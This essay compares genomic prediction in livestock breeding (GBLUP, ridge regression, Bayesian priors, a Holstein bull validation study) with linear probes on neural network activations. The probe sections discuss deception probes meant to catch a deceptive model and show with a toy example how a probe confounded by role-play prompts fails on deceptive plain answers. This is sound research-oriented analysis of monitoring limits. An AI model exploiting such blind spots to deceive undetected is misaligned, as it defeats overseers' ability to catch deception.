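# Genomic breeding values and linear probes as prediction without mechanism

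## Breeding values, linear probes and what counts as a mechanism

Genomic prediction estimates an animal's or plant's genetic merit from its DNA. A laboratory reads the DNA at tens of thousands of positions. A statistical model multiplies each reading by a small estimated effect and adds the results, and breeders use the total to choose parents for the next generation. Breeders of dairy cattle, pigs, poultry and crops use this method, mostly without knowing which genes are responsible for the effects.

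Linear probing is a method of studying neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. A researcher records the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input, multiplies each by an estimated weight, and uses the sum to predict some property, such as whether a picture shows a lion or whether a sentence is false.

Genomic breeding values and linear probes were developed separately, but their arithmetic is nearly the same. Both can predict well without anyone knowing why. Breeders have worked with this limitation for decades and have measured many of its consequences.

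### A bull and his daughters

A dairy bull gives no milk, so his DNA's effect on milk yield shows up only in his daughters, whose yields also depend on their mothers, feed and farms. Judging him therefore requires many trait records, each a measurement of one trait on one animal, such as the weight of milk a technician records on a monthly visit. *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2016) describes the old routine, in which a bull entered a progeny test at about one year of age. His owners then waited for his daughters to grow up, calve and start producing milk, and he was at least five years old by the time they could market his semen on the results.

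The owners were waiting for an estimate of the bull's breeding value, the part of his genetic merit for a trait that he passes on additively to his offspring. "Additively" means that each inherited piece of DNA adds or subtracts its own amount, regardless of what it combines with. A bull passes a random half of his DNA to each daughter, so on average a daughter receives half his breeding value. Breeders often publish that half as the "predicted transmitting ability".

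The Irish Cattle Breeding Federation's *Animal Details* record for Badger-Bluff Fanny Freddie, an American Holstein bull born in October 2004, gives a transmitting ability of 412 kg of milk in the March 2026 evaluation. His average daughter should therefore produce about 412 kg more in a lactation than the daughter of a bull at the zero point of the Irish scale. His own breeding value is twice that. The record also gives a reliability of 89%. Reliability is the square of accuracy, the correlation between predicted and true breeding value, so the accuracy is about 0.94. Daughters' records narrow the estimate of the true value, but nobody observes it directly.

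The bull Freddie became briefly famous because he was ranked before he had any daughters in milk. In January 2009, the US Department of Agriculture rated him the best bull in the country from his pedigree and more than 50,000 positions in his genome. Three years later he had 346 milking daughters, and their records supported the rating. The rating measured overall merit, of which milk was only one part. A rival, Ensenada Taboo Planet-Et, had a predicted transmitting ability for milk of 2,323 pounds, over 1,100 pounds above Freddie's, but ranked third because his daughters were expected to have shorter productive lives and conceive less readily (Longreads, 2012). Freddie's success is weak evidence for the method, since in a long enough list of bulls some early favourite will succeed by chance. The stronger evidence comes from thousands of Holsteins.

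### What a marker measures

Freddie's genotyping chip reads markers, which are positions where individuals differ by one DNA letter (a difference called a SNP). It reads a marker whether or not the letter affects anything. A causal variant is a DNA difference that itself changes the trait, and breeders call its location a quantitative trait locus, or QTL.

A marker with no effect of its own can still predict milk yield, because parents pass on DNA in long stretches. Suppose a cow many generations ago had a variant that raised her yield and, nearby on the same chromosome, the letter G where most cattle had A. Descendants who inherited that stretch got both, so animals with the G in today's herd give a little more milk, although the G does nothing. Genomic prediction depends on this tendency of alleles (alternative versions of the DNA at a position) to occur together in a population, which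 is called linkage disequilibrium.

The association between a marker and a causal variant weakens over generations because paired chromosomes swap segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, and a swap occasionally falls between the two. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, explain that breeders therefore need a steady supply of new records to re-estimate the marker effects, and that a marker closer to its causal variant stays predictive for longer. The American evaluation they describe sums the effects of 78,964 markers, then combines the sum with other genetic estimates, including one based on conventional records.

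The model estimates each marker's effect from the reference population, the animals with both genotypes and trait records, and applies those estimates to a calf that has only a genotype. Popular Science's *Using Big Data and Genomics to Create the Ultimate Dairy Cow* (2012) attributed Freddie's rating to years of meticulous record keeping across the dairy business. This method is especially useful for traits that are expensive to measure. Feed intake, for example, has been measured in a small group of cows, and their records now support a feed-efficiency estimate for every genotyped animal.

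Geneticists have tried to find the causal variants. Johnsson (2023), in *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules*, counts thousands of published associations between genome regions and economically relevant farm-animal traits, of which researchers have traced only a handful to a causal variant. Most such traits depend on thousands of variants with small effects, and the variants in a region correlate with each other, so the data cannot easily separate the causal one from its neighbours. This correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, is also what makes prediction easy. The review *Genomic selection in livestock populations* adds that researchers succeeded only where a mutation explained an unusually large share of the genetic variance.

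### From pedigrees to markers

*A short critical history of the application of genomics to animal breeding* (Blasco and Toro, 2014) traces this division of labour to the beginning of genetics, with one school searching for the factors of inheritance and the other modelling the resemblance between relatives. Animal breeding mostly followed the second school. Jay Lush, one of its founders, held that being unable to identify individual genes was "almost no handicap" to a breeder, who would act much the same even if he knew them all.

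Charles Henderson turned that attitude into a working method in 1950, when he derived what statisticians now call best linear unbiased prediction, or BLUP. It starts from the pedigree, which gives the share of DNA that two relatives should have in common on average, a quarter for half-sisters. Each animal's records inform the estimates for all its relatives, with more weight for closer ones, and the model adjusts for differences between herds and seasons. An animal with few records gets an estimate close to the average. The calculation doesn't include any individual genes. It took two decades for computers to become powerful enough for the method, and Cornell University first ran BLUP evaluations of dairy sires in 1972.

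When DNA markers became available, breeders first hoped to find individual regions of the genome with large effects, test for them, and select on the results. Mike Goddard told the genetics blog Genes to Genomes that the prevalent attitude was to try to map individual quantitative trait loci (QTL). This approach worked for some severe genetic defects but was disappointing for traits like milk yield.

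Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, proposed fitting all markers together instead of searching for the important ones. No chip could yet supply the data, so they simulated a genome with evenly spaced markers. They then tried to estimate the effects of about 50,000 marker haplotypes (combinations of neighbouring markers on one chromosome) from a limited number of trait records. Ordinary least squares could not estimate so many effects at once. Keeping only the largest effects overestimated them, and predicted the genetic values of the recorded animals' offspring with an accuracy of only 0.32. BLUP, which spread the estimated effects across the whole genome, reached 0.73. Bayesian methods, which allowed some segments to have larger effects than others, reached 0.85.

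Surprisingly, BLUP predicted well even though it made a wrong assumption about the genetics. It assumed that every segment of the genome contributed equally to the variance, which the researchers knew was far from true in their simulation, but it was still more than twice as accurate as the version that tried to select the segments with the largest effects. However, this was a simulation, and it tested predictions only one generation ahead, when the links between markers and causal variants had hardly had time to decay.

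The idea had precursors in the 1990s, but Johnsson credits the 2001 paper with the first full recipe. Ben Hayes says it then "sat in the cupboard" until chips came on the market. The first commercial cattle chip of useful density, with 54,001 markers, went on sale in December 2007, and official American evaluations followed in January 2009. *Setting the Standard* (de Koning and McIntyre, 2012) described prediction without specific knowledge of the genes as the basic premise of the field. The markers' great advantage was that they gave a usable prediction years before the daughters' records could. Wiggans and Carrillo report that genomic selection has since doubled the rate of genetic gain in American dairy cattle, mostly by halving the time between generations.

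### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Given the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney," it splits the sentence into words or parts of words and converts each into a long list of numbers. A series of layers, often dozens, then recalculates these lists one after another, and the last layer's numbers determine which word is likely to come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A typical model produces thousands of them per word at each layer, and no individual activation has a predefined meaning.

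To build a linear probe for falsehood, a researcher would collect some hundreds of such sentences and mark each as true or false. A sentence together with its mark is a labelled example. The researcher runs every sentence through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a set of weights so that the weighted sum comes out high for false sentences and low for true ones. A new sentence then gets a score from the same weights. The parts line up with the breeder's:

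| Genomic prediction | Linear probing |
|---|---|
| Markers | Activations at one layer |
| Trait records | Labels |
| Reference population | The set of labelled examples |
| Estimated marker effects | Probe weights |
| Genomic breeding value | Probe score |

The name comes from Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper on image classifiers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, and they fitted the probes without altering the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last.

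That pattern arises because the layers rearrange information about the picture until a weighted sum can pick it out. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the earlier layer it is computed from. If X is the picture, Y an early layer's activations and Z a later layer's activations, computed from Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A failed probe therefore shows only that a weighted sum could not extract the information, not that the information is missing.

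A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Its weights were random, so its own answers could only have been guesses. Yet probes on its random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. The activations carried the digit's identity in a form that a linear probe could read, but the network wasn't using it.

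Alain and Bengio also noted that a probe's labels need not be the categories that the network learned to sort. This is why researchers can use probes to detect falsehood and deception as well as lions. The labels are a weak point in the comparison with breeding. The milk yields of Freddie's daughters eventually tested the prediction about him, but somebody has to decide what counts as a deceptive answer, and no later measurement will correct a mistake in that decision.

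### Prediction, causal effect and mechanism

People who say a score "picks up" milk yield or falsehood may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the score predicts the outcome. Freddie's markers predicted how his daughters would perform, and the ResNet-50 probes predicted what a photograph showed. Checking such a claim requires new cases and a full count of hits and misses.

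A claim about causal effect goes further: change the thing that the score measures, and the outcome changes too. Horns in cattle show the gap between the two. Johnsson reports that breeders can predict from the ordinary marker chip whether an animal carries a *polled* allele, the DNA difference that makes cattle hornless. Rewriting a chip marker that merely sits near the *polled* allele would leave a calf's horns where they are. Rewriting the allele itself should remove them, and gene-editing projects in dairy breeds aim to do that. For the Sydney sentence, the corresponding experiment would be to shift the model's activations along the direction that the probe's weights define, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the model now goes on as if the sentence were true. If nothing happens, the probe has found the equivalent of a nearby marker. (If the model produces gibberish the experiment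 was too violent to mean much.)

Knowing the mechanism means knowing the parts and steps by which the cause produces its outcome, well enough to say what changing one part would do. Geneticists found the *polled* variant by statistical association, and one can know that it removes horns without knowing how. By contrast, researchers used their knowledge of how the porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome virus infects pigs to design an edit to a gene called *CD163* that would block it. That knowledge let them correctly predict, before any edited pigs existed, that the edit would make pigs resistant. Breeders could not have estimated the edit's effect from herd records because, according to Johnsson, working natural versions of it are exceedingly rare.

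An equivalent account of the Sydney sentence would identify where in the model "capital of Australia" leads to "Canberra", where the mismatch with "Sydney" registers, and how that mismatch alters the next word. In a sense, all the steps in a neural network are already known, because anyone with the file can inspect every weight and repeat the whole calculation. But a person can't predict what removing one part would do from a list of billions of multiplications, and would need a description much shorter than the network to do so.

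Which of these claims one needs depends on the job. Prediction is enough for a breeder choosing among this year's calves, provided the calves resemble the reference population, but not for someone editing an embryo. It may be enough at first for a developer who relies on a probe to catch a deceptive model, but may stop being enough as the inputs change or as further training changes the model. The question is how much to trust a score that has predicted well so far when nobody has shown that changing what it measures would change the outcome, and nobody can describe the steps in between.

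## How both predictors are calculated

GBLUP, or genomic best linear unbiased prediction, is a widely used way to calculate genomic breeding values. It is Henderson's BLUP, but it uses the animals' measured similarity at the markers instead of the similarity expected from their pedigree. Full siblings share half their DNA on average, but the share varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in cattle according to VanRaden (2008), *Efficient Methods to Compute Genomic Predictions*. A pedigree can't show which pairs are more alike than others.

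### From marker counts to a breeding value

The model splits each animal's record into three parts:

y = μ + g + e

Here y is the record, μ is the mean, g is the animal's genetic value and e is everything else, such as feed, weather and measurement error. The breeder observes only y. (For a dairy bull, y is an average over his daughters, and the full equations give more weight to bulls with more daughters. The version below treats all records as equally informative.)

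GBLUP estimates g by comparing animals with each other. VanRaden codes each marker as −1 for an animal with two copies of one allele, 1 for two copies of the other, and 0 for one of each. He then subtracts the marker's average, 2(p − 0.5), where p is the frequency of the second allele. The results form a table Z, with one row per animal and one column per marker.

To compare two animals, the program multiplies their counts at each marker and adds up the products. A marker raises the total if both animals depart from the average in the same direction, and lowers it if they depart in opposite directions. Sharing a rare allele adds more than sharing a common one because a rare allele is further from the average. The totals for all pairs of animals form the similarity matrix, G = ZZ′.

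The predicted genetic value of animal i is then

ĝᵢ = Gᵢ(G + λI)⁻¹(y − μ)

where Gᵢ is the row of similarities between animal i and the animals with records, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is easiest to read the formula from right to left. The program subtracts the mean from every record. Multiplying by the inverse of G + λI turns these deviations into one weight per recorded animal, and reduces the weight of records that partly repeat each other, as those of close relatives do. The program then multiplies each weight by that animal's similarity to i and adds up the results.

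The number λ is the ratio of residual variance to marker-effect variance. A large λ means the records are noisy or the marker effects are small, and it pulls every prediction towards the mean. Breeders can calculate λ from heritability, h², which is the share of the variation in records that comes from additive genetic differences. VanRaden also divides G by 2Σp(1 − p), summed over all markers, to put the similarities on the same scale as pedigree relationships. This leaves the predictions unchanged if λ is divided by the same number.

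This example uses four animals and two markers, A and B. Animals 1 and 2 score −1 at both markers, and animals 3 and 4 score +1 at both. Marker A is a causal variant with a true effect of 2 per unit of score, and B has no effect. The animals' records are −2, −2, 2 and 2, with a mean of zero. Each allele has a frequency of one half, so centring leaves the scores unchanged and VanRaden's scaling factor is 1. We set λ to 2, which corresponds to a heritability of one third.

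Each animal has a similarity of 2 to itself and to its double, and −2 to the other two. The matrix calculation gives the four records weights of −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A new calf that scores (+1, +1) has similarities of −2, −2, 2 and 2 to the four animals. Each similarity multiplied by its weight is 0.4, so the calf's predicted value is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Its true value is 2. The prediction is too low because λ allows for noise in the records, and these records contain none.

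### The same prediction from marker effects

The breeder could instead estimate an effect for each marker and add them up. With more markers than records, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, so ridge regression adds a penalty on large effects. It chooses the list of marker effects u that minimises the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared effects. The solution is

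û = (Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′(y − μ)

and an animal's predicted value is its own row of marker counts multiplied by û.

In the example, A and B have identical columns, so they must get the same effect, a. The equation reduces to (4 + 4 + 2)a = 8, so a is 0.8. The prediction for the calf with (+1, +1) is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, as before.

The two methods always agree, and the proof takes two lines. Z′(ZZ′ + λI) and (Z′Z + λI)Z′ are both equal to Z′ZZ′ + λZ′. Multiplying each side by the two inverses gives

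(Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′ = Z′(ZZ′ + λI)⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by a calf's marker counts and by (y − μ) leaves the ridge prediction on the left and the GBLUP prediction on the right. *Genome-enabled Prediction of Complex Traits with Kernel Methods* (Gianola, Morota and Crossa, 2014) credits Henderson (1977) with this result and notes that others rediscovered it decades later.

The choice between them therefore depends on which is more practical to compute. VanRaden tested his programs on simulated data for 2,967 Holstein bulls with 50,000 markers each. A 50,000-by-50,000 table was too large to invert, so he solved for the marker effects by iteration and used the much smaller animal-by-animal table to calculate expected reliabilities. In this simulation, markers raised the reliability of predictions for young bulls from 32% with pedigree alone to 63%.

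Because of this equivalence, for prediction a list of marker effects is interchangeable with a table of how similar the animals are to each other. The effects can therefore reflect family resemblance as much as nearby genes, even though each is assigned to a marker in the DNA.

### When two markers come apart

Suppose a chromosome swap separates the two markers, and a calf is born with +1 at A and −1 at B. Its true value is 2, because only A affects it, but its predicted value is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. GBLUP also predicts 0, because this calf's similarity to each of the four recorded animals is zero.

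More records from the two original types of animal would not change the prediction for the recombinant calf. With n such animals, each marker's estimated effect is n/(n + 1), so a thousand animals would bring both effects to 0.999, and the prediction would still be zero. But if one recombinant (+1, −1) with a record of 2 joined the original four animals, with the mean and λ unchanged, the estimated effect of A would rise to 1.3, that of B would fall to 0.3, and the next recombinant calf would get a prediction of 1.0.

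Stricker, Fernando and colleagues work out the general case in *On the inverse association between the number of QTL and the trait-specific genomic relationship* (2024). They split a candidate's marker counts into the part that a weighted combination of the reference animals can reproduce and the remainder. The records contain no information about the genetic value in the remainder. They call the reproducible part's share of the total sum of squares k². This is the highest reliability that a prediction for the candidate can reach, however many similar records the breeder adds. In the example, k² is 1 for a calf with (+1, +1) and 0 for the recombinant.

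### Fitting a probe

A probe's score has the same form as a sum of marker effects:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and w is the list of weights. w·h means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products, and the constant b sets where the score crosses zero. For a deception probe, a positive score would mean "deceptive".

There are two common ways to find w. The simpler one is to average the activations over the deceptive examples, average them over the honest examples, and subtract the second average from the first. The researcher can then choose b so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages.

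Penalised logistic regression instead converts the score into a probability of deception, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and chooses w and b to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−tᵢsᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where tᵢ is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The sum on the left is large when the probe puts examples on the wrong side of zero. The term on the right is the same penalty that ridge regression uses.

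Both kinds of probe can also be written in terms of similarity. Their weights are a combination of the training examples, w = Σcᵢhᵢ, so a new input's score is Σcᵢ(hᵢ·h) + b, a weighted sum of its similarities to the labelled examples. The methods differ in their coefficients. GBLUP calculates them as (G + λI)⁻¹(y − μ). The difference of means gives every deceptive example the same positive coefficient and every honest one the same negative coefficient. In logistic regression, cᵢ is tᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/λ, where qᵢ is the probability that the fitted probe assigns to the correct label, so an example that the probe classifies correctly with high confidence contributes little. Fitting a probe by ridge regression on labels of +1 and −1 would be the same calculation as GBLUP.

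A probe's labels are usually yes-or-no judgements rather than measurements, so its loss function, the quantity that the fit minimises, also differs from GBLUP's. GBLUP uses squared error, which penalises a prediction as much for being too high as for being too low. Its predictions are therefore in units of the trait, and its λ can be interpreted in terms of variances. A probe usually uses logistic loss, which keeps falling as a score moves further onto the correct side of zero. Researchers usually choose a probe's λ by trying several values and checking which works best on held-out examples.

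I think the origin of the inputs is the most important difference.

A calf's markers are fixed at conception, so the chip gives the same result whatever farm the calf grows up on. Inheritance shuffles DNA at known rates, so breeders can estimate how quickly the association between two neighbouring markers will weaken over generations. A network's activations, by contrast, depend on the prompt and on the network's training, and further training can change what an activation correlates with. Researchers have no comparable law for predicting the rate at which two properties that coincided in the labelled examples will stop coinciding when the probe is used.

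Suppose the markers in the two-marker example are now activations, where A tracks whether the answer is deceptive and B tracks whether the prompt asks for role-play. (In a real model, such properties would usually be spread over many activations.) A researcher collects two deceptive answers by asking the model to play a swindler, and two honest answers by asking plain questions. Every deceptive example therefore scores (+1, +1), and every honest one scores (−1, −1).

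The difference of means gives both activations a weight of 2. Logistic regression with λ = 2 gives both about 0.52, so a deceptive answer in a role-play scores 1.04, which is a probability of 0.74. The probe would correctly classify every held-out example built in the same way. But a deceptive answer to a plain question, with activations (+1, −1), scores zero with either method, or a probability of 0.5, and so does an honest answer in a role-play.

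### Effects that the records cannot determine

In the breeding version of the example, any two marker effects that add up to 1.6 give the same predictions for the four recorded animals. A could have 1.6 and B nothing, or A could have 5 and B −3.4. Ridge regression gives each marker 0.8 because it penalizes the sum of squared effects, which is smallest for an equal split (1.28, against 2.56 if one marker gets everything). Statisticians say that the individual effects are not identified, because the records don't determine the split.

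When markers outnumber records, the records alone cannot determine a unique set of marker effects, even if no two markers agree perfectly. VanRaden fitted his simulated Holstein predictions on 2,175 older bulls and kept the younger ones for testing. With 50,000 markers, there are at least 47,825 independent ways to change the marker effects without changing any of the older bulls' fitted values. Probes with more activations than labelled examples have the same problem, and many different directions can separate the examples equally well.

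Even with unlimited data, a marker's estimated effect need not equal the effect of a causal variant. *Genomic Heritability* (de los Campos, Sorensen and Gianola, 2015) defines a marker's effect as the coefficient it would get if true genetic values were regressed on all the markers in the whole population. For a single marker near a single causal variant, this is the variant's effect multiplied by the slope from regressing the variant's allele count on the marker's. If the chip included every causal variant, each would get its true additive effect and every other marker would get zero.

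So marker effects would match causal effects under ideal conditions, but the regression can separate those effects only if the markers differ from each other in some animals. If markers A and B always agree in a population, the regression has no unique solution, even with unlimited records.

### The Bayesian alphabet

The ridge penalty can also be read as an assumption about genetics. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what an analyst assumes before seeing the data. Ridge regression and GBLUP correspond to a prior in which every marker's effect comes from the same normal distribution, so that all markers have some effect and very large effects are rare. Geneticists have proposed many alternatives, and named them with so many letters that the collection became known as the "Bayesian alphabet". *Application of Bayesian genomic prediction methods to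 genome-wide association analyses* describes several of them:

| Method | Prior for each marker's effect |
|---|---|
| GBLUP or ridge regression | One normal distribution for all markers |
| BayesA | A normal distribution with a separate variance for each marker |
| BayesB | Zero with a probability π that the analyst sets, otherwise as in BayesA |
| BayesC | Zero with probability π, otherwise from one normal distribution |

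BayesA shrinks small estimates of marker effects heavily and leaves large ones closer to their original size. BayesB and BayesC can also drop markers. BayesCπ, a version of BayesC, estimates π, the proportion of markers with no effect, from the data.

These priors improve accuracy when the trait matches their assumptions. *Opportunities and computational challenges in large-scale whole-genome sequencing data analysis* (Ben Zaabza, Ferdosi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a simulation in which BayesB reached an accuracy of 0.87 for a trait with 100 causal variants, against 0.58 for GBLUP. With 1,000 variants, BayesB reached 0.67 and GBLUP 0.60, and with 10,000 both reached 0.58. The review reports that Bayesian methods have not shown the same advantage on real data, probably because real traits have more causal variants than the simulated ones.

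None of these priors would change the recombinant calf's prediction from zero. Nothing in the records distinguishes A from B, so any prior that treats them alike gives them the same average effect. BayesB might put substantial probability on "only A matters" and "only B matters", but it would give them equal probability. Separating the two effects requires a recombinant record or outside knowledge, for example that A changes a protein involved in making milk.

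*Priors in Whole-Genome Regression* (Gianola, 2013) made this a general objection to using the Bayesian alphabet to study genetic architecture, meaning how many variants affect a trait and how large their effects are. As Gianola and colleagues later summarised it, n records can identify at most n parameters. The prior must influence the rest, so an analyst who assumes a few large effects will tend to find them. Predictions can still be good because they depend on combinations of effects that the records constrain.

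*Additive Genetic Variability and the Bayesian Alphabet* (Gianola, de los Campos and colleagues, 2009) warned against confusing genetic variance with the variance in a Bayesian prior. A variant with a fixed effect a contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the genetic variance of a population, where p is the allele frequency. The prior variance can describe the analyst's uncertainty about a. Setting it to zero would mean that the analyst was certain of the effect, which could still be large.

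Habier, Fernando and colleagues (2011) were more hopeful in *Extension of the bayesian alphabet for genomic selection*. In their simulations, BayesCπ's estimate of π changed with the true number of causal variants, and they concluded that it does provide information about genetic architecture. In North American Holstein bulls, they inferred that milk yield and fat yield have variants with larger effects than protein yield does.

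Their results support a limited version of that claim. The estimate of π is not a count of genes, because it also changed with the amount of training data. Comparing estimates for traits recorded on similar numbers of the same bulls is more defensible. They also found that methods with different priors had similar accuracies, which strengthens Gianola's point, because if incompatible assumptions about the genes predict about equally well, accurate predictions are poor evidence for any of them.

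### How accurate a prediction should be

A breeder can estimate the accuracy of a prediction before collecting any data. The formula comes from Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*:

accuracy = √(Nh²/(Nh² + M))

N is the number of records, h² is heritability, and M is the number of independent effects to estimate. Daetwyler and colleagues counted independent positions in the genome. Later users of the formula count independent segments, because neighbouring markers are correlated.

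If the trait is scaled so that its total variance is 1, its genetic variance is h². Estimating one effect from N records adds an error with a variance of about 1/N to each new animal's prediction, so estimating M effects adds about M/N. The predictions then have a variance of h² + M/N, of which only h² is signal. Their correlation with the true values is therefore √(h²/(h² + M/N)), which is the formula above.

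With 1,000 segments and a heritability of 0.3, the expected accuracy is 0.71 for 3,333 records and 0.87 for 10,000. A breeder can calculate this accuracy without knowing where any causal variant is or what it does. Daetwyler and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 400 records, 20,000 positions and a heritability of 0.5. The expected accuracy was 0.100, and the simulated accuracy was 0.097 when every position had an effect and 0.101 when 95% of them had none.

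The formula also works for yes-or-no traits such as disease, with an adjusted heritability. For a disease that affects 10% of people, with as many records as positions and a heritability of 0.5 for the underlying risk, the expected accuracy is 0.38 in a random sample and 0.53 if half the sample has the disease. Probe datasets often have a similarly even split of positive and negative examples. However, the formula assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and the prompts a researcher writes are rarely a random sample of those a model will receive.

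It also assumes that the effects are additive and independent, and that the markers capture all the genetic variance. It leaves out any gain from a method that concentrates on the relevant markers, which can depend on the number of causal variants. That number can also matter when the reference population is small. In a maize simulation with ten reference lines, Stricker and colleagues calculated k² from the markers relevant to each trait. Its average fell from 0.9 for a trait with 10 causal variants to 0.25 for one with 1,000.

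M is the hardest quantity to estimate. It depends on effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. A population descended from few ancestors shares longer stretches of DNA, so it has fewer independent segments. One formula in the review by Ben Zaabza and colleagues gives about 1,300 segments for an effective size of 100 and thirty chromosomes of typical cattle length. The same review uses 3,000 in a worked example for Holsteins and cites an estimate of around 15,000 for the breed. With 10,000 records and a heritability of 0.3, these three values of M imply accuracies of 0.84, 0.71 and 0.41.

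The formula also implies that accuracy approaches 1 as records accumulate. With 3,000 segments and a heritability of 0.3, a million records should give an accuracy above 0.99. Ben Zaabza and colleagues cite an evaluation with about 3.9 million genotyped animals in which the highest accuracy was 0.88. They attribute such shortfalls to wrong assumptions in the models, which more data does not correct.

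## Predicting Holstein bulls from 38,416 markers

VanRaden's 2008 tests used simulated bulls. In *Reliability of genomic predictions for North American Holstein bulls* (2009), VanRaden, Van Tassell and colleagues tried the method on real bulls. They used the genetic evaluations of August 2003 to predict the merit of 1,759 young Holsteins, then compared the predictions with the records the bulls' daughters had accumulated by 2008.

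### A forecast from 2003

The DNA came mostly from stored semen. Artificial-insemination companies in the United States and Canada had routinely sent samples to a shared repository when they enrolled young bulls in progeny tests. The chip gave reliable readings at 51,386 markers. The researchers dropped those whose rarer allele had a frequency below 5% in Holsteins, which left 40,426. They reached the final 38,416 by removing another 2,010 that, like markers A and B in the example above, matched some other marker in all or all but a few of the 5,335 bulls.

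The reference population was 3,576 bulls born from 1952 to 1998, most of them after 1994. Each had a reliability of at least 75% in 2003 for net merit, the American index of lifetime profit. The researchers considered genotyping only the bulls with the most extreme evaluations, which would have helped them find major genes, but decided against it because they wanted a realistic estimate of accuracy.

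The 1,759 bulls to be predicted were born from 1999 to 2002, so they were one to four years old in August 2003. By 2008 each had at least ten daughters with records. How easily a bull's own calves are born can be recorded much earlier than milk yield, and some of the bulls already had evaluations for this trait in 2003. For this trait, the researchers tested only the 552 bulls that had no offspring by then.

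A simpler test would have assigned bulls to the two groups at random. This would have put some fathers in the test group and their sons in the reference population, and sons' records provide a lot of information about their fathers. *Genomic analysis of dominance effects on milk production and conformation traits* calls this "a case of no interest in reality", because a breeder choosing a young bull has no records from the bull's descendants. A split by time removes that advantage. It also allows conditions to change between fitting and testing, as they do in practice. For example, the net merit formula changed in 2006 to include stillbirths.

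The choice of split can change the measured accuracy substantially. In a chicken study, *Accuracy of genomic prediction for growth and carcass traits*, a random split gave an accuracy 0.114 higher than a split that kept siblings on the same side. *Accuracy of genomic predictions in Bos indicus (Nellore) cattle* reports accuracies 41% lower on average when the groups were as unrelated as possible than when they were random. The Holstein test was less strict, since many of the young bulls had fathers and grandfathers in the reference population. This is realistic for a breeder, who will have those relatives' records too.

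The forecast was retrospective, so the researchers could compare several models against the 2008 results. This gave them some room to pick the one that fit best, but the two models they reported differed by only one percentage point on average.

### What the markers added

Before genotyping, the best guess about a young bull was his parent average, the mean of his parents' transmitting abilities. Full brothers have the same parent average, so they got the same prediction.

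VanRaden and colleagues compared this baseline with two genomic models, a linear one (GBLUP) and a nonlinear one that allowed for large effects, as BayesA does. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in daughters' performance that a prediction accounts for. Averaged over 27 traits, R² was 19% for parent average, 36% for the linear model and 37% for the nonlinear one.

| Trait | R², parent average | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Reliability, parent average | Reliability, nonlinear |
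|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net merit | 11% | 28% | 28% | 30% | 53% |
| Milk yield | 28% | 47% | 49% | 35% | 58% |
| Fat yield | 15% | 42% | 44% | 35% | 68% |
| Fat percentage | 25% | 55% | 63% | 35% | 78% |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | 20% | 30% | 29% | 25% | 41% |
| Sire calving ease | 17% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 35% |
| Average of 27 traits | 19% | 36% | 37% | 27% | 50% |

The genomic predictions also used pedigree. None of the young bulls' mothers had been genotyped, so a prediction from markers alone would have left out the information in the mothers' records. To include it, the researchers added about half of the published parent average to the marker-based prediction and subtracted about half of a parent average calculated only from genotyped ancestors. The difference between the two parent averages reflects the information from ungenotyped relatives.

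For 18 of the 27 traits, the baseline was weaker than it should have been. Nobody had stored the 2003 parent averages for body conformation and calving ease, so the researchers substituted an index based on the father and the mother's father, which ignored the mother's own records. The weaker baseline doesn't explain the markers' advantage, because the nonlinear model's average gain in R² was larger for the nine traits with a proper parent average (21 percentage points) than for the others (17).

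### From R² to reliability

R² measures how well a prediction matches the daughters' records. Converting it to reliability, which measures how well the prediction matches the bull's true breeding value, takes several steps.

A bull's published evaluation is a weighted mean of his daughters' performance and his parent average. Testing parent average against it would partly be testing parent average against itself. VanRaden and colleagues removed the overlap with

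daughter deviation = (published evaluation − parent average)/b + parent average

where b is the weight that the evaluation gives to the daughters. Suppose a bull has a parent average of 100 kg of milk, a published evaluation of 180 kg and a b of 0.8. His daughter deviation is then 80/0.8 + 100 = 200 kg.

Daughter deviations still contain noise. If this noise is unrelated to the prediction, R² equals the prediction's reliability multiplied by the reliability of the daughter deviations, R_dau. Dividing R² by R_dau therefore gives the prediction's reliability.

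The researchers also adjusted for selection. Breeders had chosen the young bulls' parents from the best animals, so the parent averages varied less than in an unselected population and had less chance to show a correlation. Published reliabilities assume no selection. To put the results on the published scale, the researchers added the shortfall they observed for parent average:

realised reliability = genomic R²/R_dau + (published reliability of parent average − parent average R²/R_dau)

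For fat yield, parent average had an R² of 15% and a reliability of 17% after the noise correction, which implies an R_dau of about 0.88. Dividing the nonlinear model's R² of 44% by 0.88 gives 50%. The published reliability of parent average was 35%, so the adjustment adds 35 − 17 = 18 points, which brings the model's realised reliability to 68%.

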